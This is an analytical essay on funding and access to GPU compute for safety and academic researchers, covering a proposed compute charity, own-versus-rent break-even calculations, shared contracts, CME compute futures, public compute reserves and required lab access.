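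Cash can't get a researcher compute when every seller is sold out. In spring 2026, it would have covered the higher price, but researchers still couldn't have used it to get 64 linked H100s.

### Just Compute

Tyler John's *Just Compute* proposes a charity that would raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips and give academics and nonprofits time on them. It would support safety research, AI for science, AI ethics and other work with social benefits. John argues that good researchers could then do such work without joining an AI lab, and that the charity would appeal to donors because they could earmark gifts for the research they care about.

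John also suggests that the charity would slow the labs down by using chips they would otherwise get, but the effect would be small. $1 billion buys about 45,000 GPUs at $22,000 each. Even if all of them would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, whose stock of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents was growing fourfold a year, the loss would set OpenAI back by about a week.

One reader asked why the same organization should buy chips, run a data center and vet grant applicants, which are quite different jobs. The reader also asked why applicants should prefer credits on the charity's own cloud to dollars, which they could spend on any cloud or on other things. Another reply defended buying chips on the grounds that GPU-hours may be too cheap today. If AI systems learn to automate valuable research, chips bought now would gain value, unlike a fund of dollars, although there might be cleverer ways to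 make that bet.

John conceded that running a data center probably doesn't make sense and is "likely way too much overhead". He had wanted to give researchers a reliable supply and to take chips from the labs without displacing other cloud customers. He did not concede the point about cash, replying that a charity that gives only compute can specialize and has a clearer story to tell donors.

Another objection was that donors would rather support their favorite research than a mixture. The reply was that most major donors lack the time or expertise to vet projects and would rather pay someone else to do it.

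I think the objection to bundling applies to the data center but not to owning chips. A charity can buy servers and pay a company to house them, while an outside panel chooses the projects. Whether this is better than giving cash depends mostly on how heavily the machines are used.

### When is owning cheaper than renting?

Let *K* be the price of a GPU with its share of the server, *L* the years it lasts, *E* the yearly running cost and *r* the hourly rent of a similar chip. Owning is cheaper if researchers use the GPU for more than this share of the year:

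*u* = (*K*/*L* + *E*) / (8,760 × *r*)

We use Harvard's $22,000 for *K* and four years for *L*, with no resale value. We assume that power, cooling and space cost $2,500 a year per GPU. About half of that is electricity, at 1.4 kilowatts per GPU and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. We also assume that an engineer costs $200,000 a year, and that a cluster of 256 GPUs needs two engineers while a single eight-GPU server takes a quarter of one engineer's time.

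The cluster then costs about $9,560 per GPU each year, and the single server $14,250. The table gives the break-even use for each, starting from October's rent.

| What happens | 256 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Rent stays at $2.73 | 40% | 60% |
| Rent doubles to $5.46 | 20% | 30% |
| Rent falls 23% a year as chips improve | 57% | 85% |
| Chips are useless after two years | 63% | 83% |
| Rent halves at once | 80% | Never cheaper |

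If rents double, owning costs less than renting even for a cluster that stands idle three quarters of the time. Improvements in chips weaken the case for owning. Epoch AI reports that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If rents fell to match, renting a given amount of computing would get 23% cheaper every year, and owning an old chip would save less and less.

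BCG's figures show how quickly this can happen. BCG puts the H100's rent at $8 an hour at its early 2024 peak, well above SemiAnalysis' figures for that period, and at $1.96 in late 2025. With the costs assumed here, the cluster's break-even would have risen from 14% to 56% in under two years. Rents have since risen even though newer chips were available, which lowered the break-even again, but nobody who bought H100s in 2025 could have counted on that.

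Many organizations use their chips far less than they expect to. BCG cites an estimate by the company Cast.AI that some businesses use as little as 5% of the capacity in their GPU clusters. At that rate, each hour of useful work on the 256-GPU cluster would cost about $22. A charity that owns chips therefore needs to give many users with different schedules quick access to them.

### Sharing a long contract

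Groups that can't afford to own a cluster could sign a contract for one together. Sellers who refuse orders for eight chips would accept a single order for 512.

Research groups could rent fewer chips by sharing a cluster. Suppose 20 groups each need 64 H100s for one month in four, at unrelated times. If each rented its own chips all year, they would pay for 1,280 and use a quarter of them on average. Only five groups need chips in an average month, so they could share 512, enough for eight groups at once. More than eight groups would need chips in only about one month in 25, and on average 62% of the cluster would be in use.

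Sharing wouldn't necessarily make compute cheaper. At April's one-year price of $2.40, each hour used would cost about $3.90, more than October's median advertised on-demand rate of $3.53. The groups could lower that to $2.67 by filling idle time with less urgent jobs until the chips were busy 90% of the time. The main benefit of sharing is that chips are available when a project needs them. But if half the groups are working toward the same conference deadline, their busy months coincide and these estimates no longer hold.

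Someone also has to guarantee the payments. A three-year contract for 512 H100s at $2.40 per GPU-hour costs about $32 million, and most research grants end long before the contract would. A foundation could sign the contract and give research groups access to the GPUs, with new grantees taking over the share of those who leave.

If rents fall, the members still pay the old price. If they need fewer chips than they booked, they may have to pay for the extra ones too, since BCG finds that buyers today can do little with spare reservations except sell them back to the original seller. SF Compute runs a marketplace with resale built in. EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Jasper Zhang, who points out that a company can protect itself against rising prices and still pay for machines it no longer needs. A resale market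 would make shared contracts much less risky and give small renters another place to look for chips.

### Could a nonprofit use compute futures?

A futures contract fixes a price today for something on a later date. The compute futures that the exchange operator CME plans to offer would settle in cash, so no chips would change hands. If an index of GPU rents ends above the agreed price, the buyer receives the difference, and if it ends below, the buyer pays the difference.

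CME's compute futures would suit a small buyer's budget. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets each contract at 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month, which was worth about $2,000 for an H100 in October. Buyers could fix prices up to 36 months ahead. A non-member of the exchange would pay $5.50 to trade a contract electronically and $1.35 to settle it, which is under a cent per GPU-hour in total before any broker's fee.

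A nonprofit that will need eight H100s for six months could buy 48 contracts, covering 35,040 GPU-hours, at $2.80 per GPU-hour. If the index averages $3.50, the nonprofit receives about $24,500, which covers the increase in its rent. If the index averages $2.10, it pays out the same amount but saves about as much on rent. Either way, it can plan on spending about $98,000.

In practice, the protection would be less complete. Futures exchanges demand collateral and collect losses daily, so the nonprofit might need cash equal to a quarter of its compute budget before it had saved anything on rent. The index may also differ from the price the nonprofit pays. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, the contracts will cover only the H100 and B200 and will follow Silicon Data's indexes of on-demand rents at neoclouds. Silicon Data's H100 price barely changed in March 2026,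 while SemiAnalysis' price for one-year contracts rose 13%. Futures would have paid almost nothing to anyone renewing a contract that month.

They also wouldn't have helped when machines sold out. If clouds run out of GPUs at fixed prices, the index doesn't rise, so the buyer gets neither chips nor cash. Contracts that deliver actual GPU time would solve this. BCG considers delivery impractical, but the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), has asked for comments on such contracts, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). One start-up has raised money partly to build the technology for them (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

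CME's futures had apparently not started trading by mid-November 2026. The company had aimed for October 5, but the CFTC extended its review to November 9. According to *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기* (정, 2026), the concerns behind the delay include opaque pricing and the risk that powerful companies could manipulate prices. In mid-November CME's website still listed the launch as "later this year", subject to review. Two other exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval on November 18.

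*CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in August that Kalshi, an exchange best known for bets on future events, already offered a similar product, and that CME's chief executive was asking why his own company's review was taking so long.

A foundation could use futures more easily than its grantees. Few small nonprofits have anyone who trades derivatives, and a mistake could cost them more than a rise in compute prices would. The foundation could hedge the price of renting 5,000 H100s for a year with 60,000 contracts, pay about $411,000 in exchange fees, and promise its grantees a fixed number of GPU hours.

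Futures might help even small renters who never trade them. BCG argues that an active futures market could give cloud companies the predictable income that lenders want, even without a large customer, and estimates that cheaper loans would save the industry about $26 billion a year. A cloud company that no longer needed a five-year customer to satisfy its lenders would have less reason to refuse a two-week one. This benefit is still speculative because it depends on a large and active futures market.

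### Reserving public time for safety

Governments could set aside a fixed share of time on their research computers for safety research. Britain already guarantees time to its AI Security Institute, though it doesn't publish the amount. A 5% share of the five American machines on NAIRR's January list would supply about 600,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for 120 projects of 5,000 hours each. The same share of Isambard-AI would supply 2.4 million GPU-hours.

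Reserving a share of a government computer's time for safety researchers needs little new money, but the time comes from scientists in other fields. The share also protects safety researchers only from competition for that machine, not from the government replacing it with a smaller one.

A reserve needs a definition of safety research, and applicants will stretch whatever definition the government picks. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, is both a safety project and a way to improve a product. Requiring grantees to publish their results would help, since a company would gain less from using the reserve for its products. If too few researchers propose good projects, chips could stand idle while other scientists wait, so operators should release unclaimed time to them after a few weeks.

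In the United States, the reserve would also leave out people without an institutional affiliation, whom both national programs exclude. A nonprofit could give independent researchers access by taking them on as affiliates, without any change to the machines.

### Making labs provide access

A law or an agreement could require labs to give outsiders compute. Under AI Futures Project's proposal for a minimum safety share, labs could meet part of the requirement by donating compute to nonprofits. A donation of 5,000 H100-equivalents would be half a percent of the compute Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025.

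But this is an expensive way to supply ordinary chips. Based on Dylan Patel's figures for Anthropic, a lab with customers waiting could lose $3–5 million in sales by handing over chip time that costs it $1 million. It would be better off paying for researchers to rent chips elsewhere. The $120 million a year for 5,000 H100s is less than 0.2% of what Anthropic and OpenAI together spend on compute, based on Anthropic's annualized second-quarter spending and OpenAI's plan for 2026. A small levy could therefore pay for the chips at less cost to the labs than handing over chip time, provided somebody independent distributes the money.

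Required access makes more sense for what researchers can't buy anywhere else, such as tests of an unreleased model or experiments on a closed model's activations. Testing needn't cost a lab much, since a hundred evaluations as large as Narayanan's would come to about $4 million at the prices evaluators paid. Evaluators need the rule to give them permission early enough to matter and rate limits high enough to finish the work.

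Access to activations is harder to arrange. The National Deep Inference Fabric shows that people can experiment on a model without receiving its parameters, but a lab might fear that enough saved activations would help a rival copy the model. The lab could limit how many activations each researcher saves. It could also have staff review experiments first, but that would slow the work and show the lab what its critics were looking for.

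A lab that dislikes the rule could also comply by offering a slow service or an outdated model. The agreement would have to specify the model version, the number of requests per minute and the start date, and let someone outside the lab choose the researchers. OpenAI's failure to give its own safety team the compute it had promised suggests that a voluntary pledge with neither such terms nor a penalty for breaking it gives researchers little protection when chips are short.
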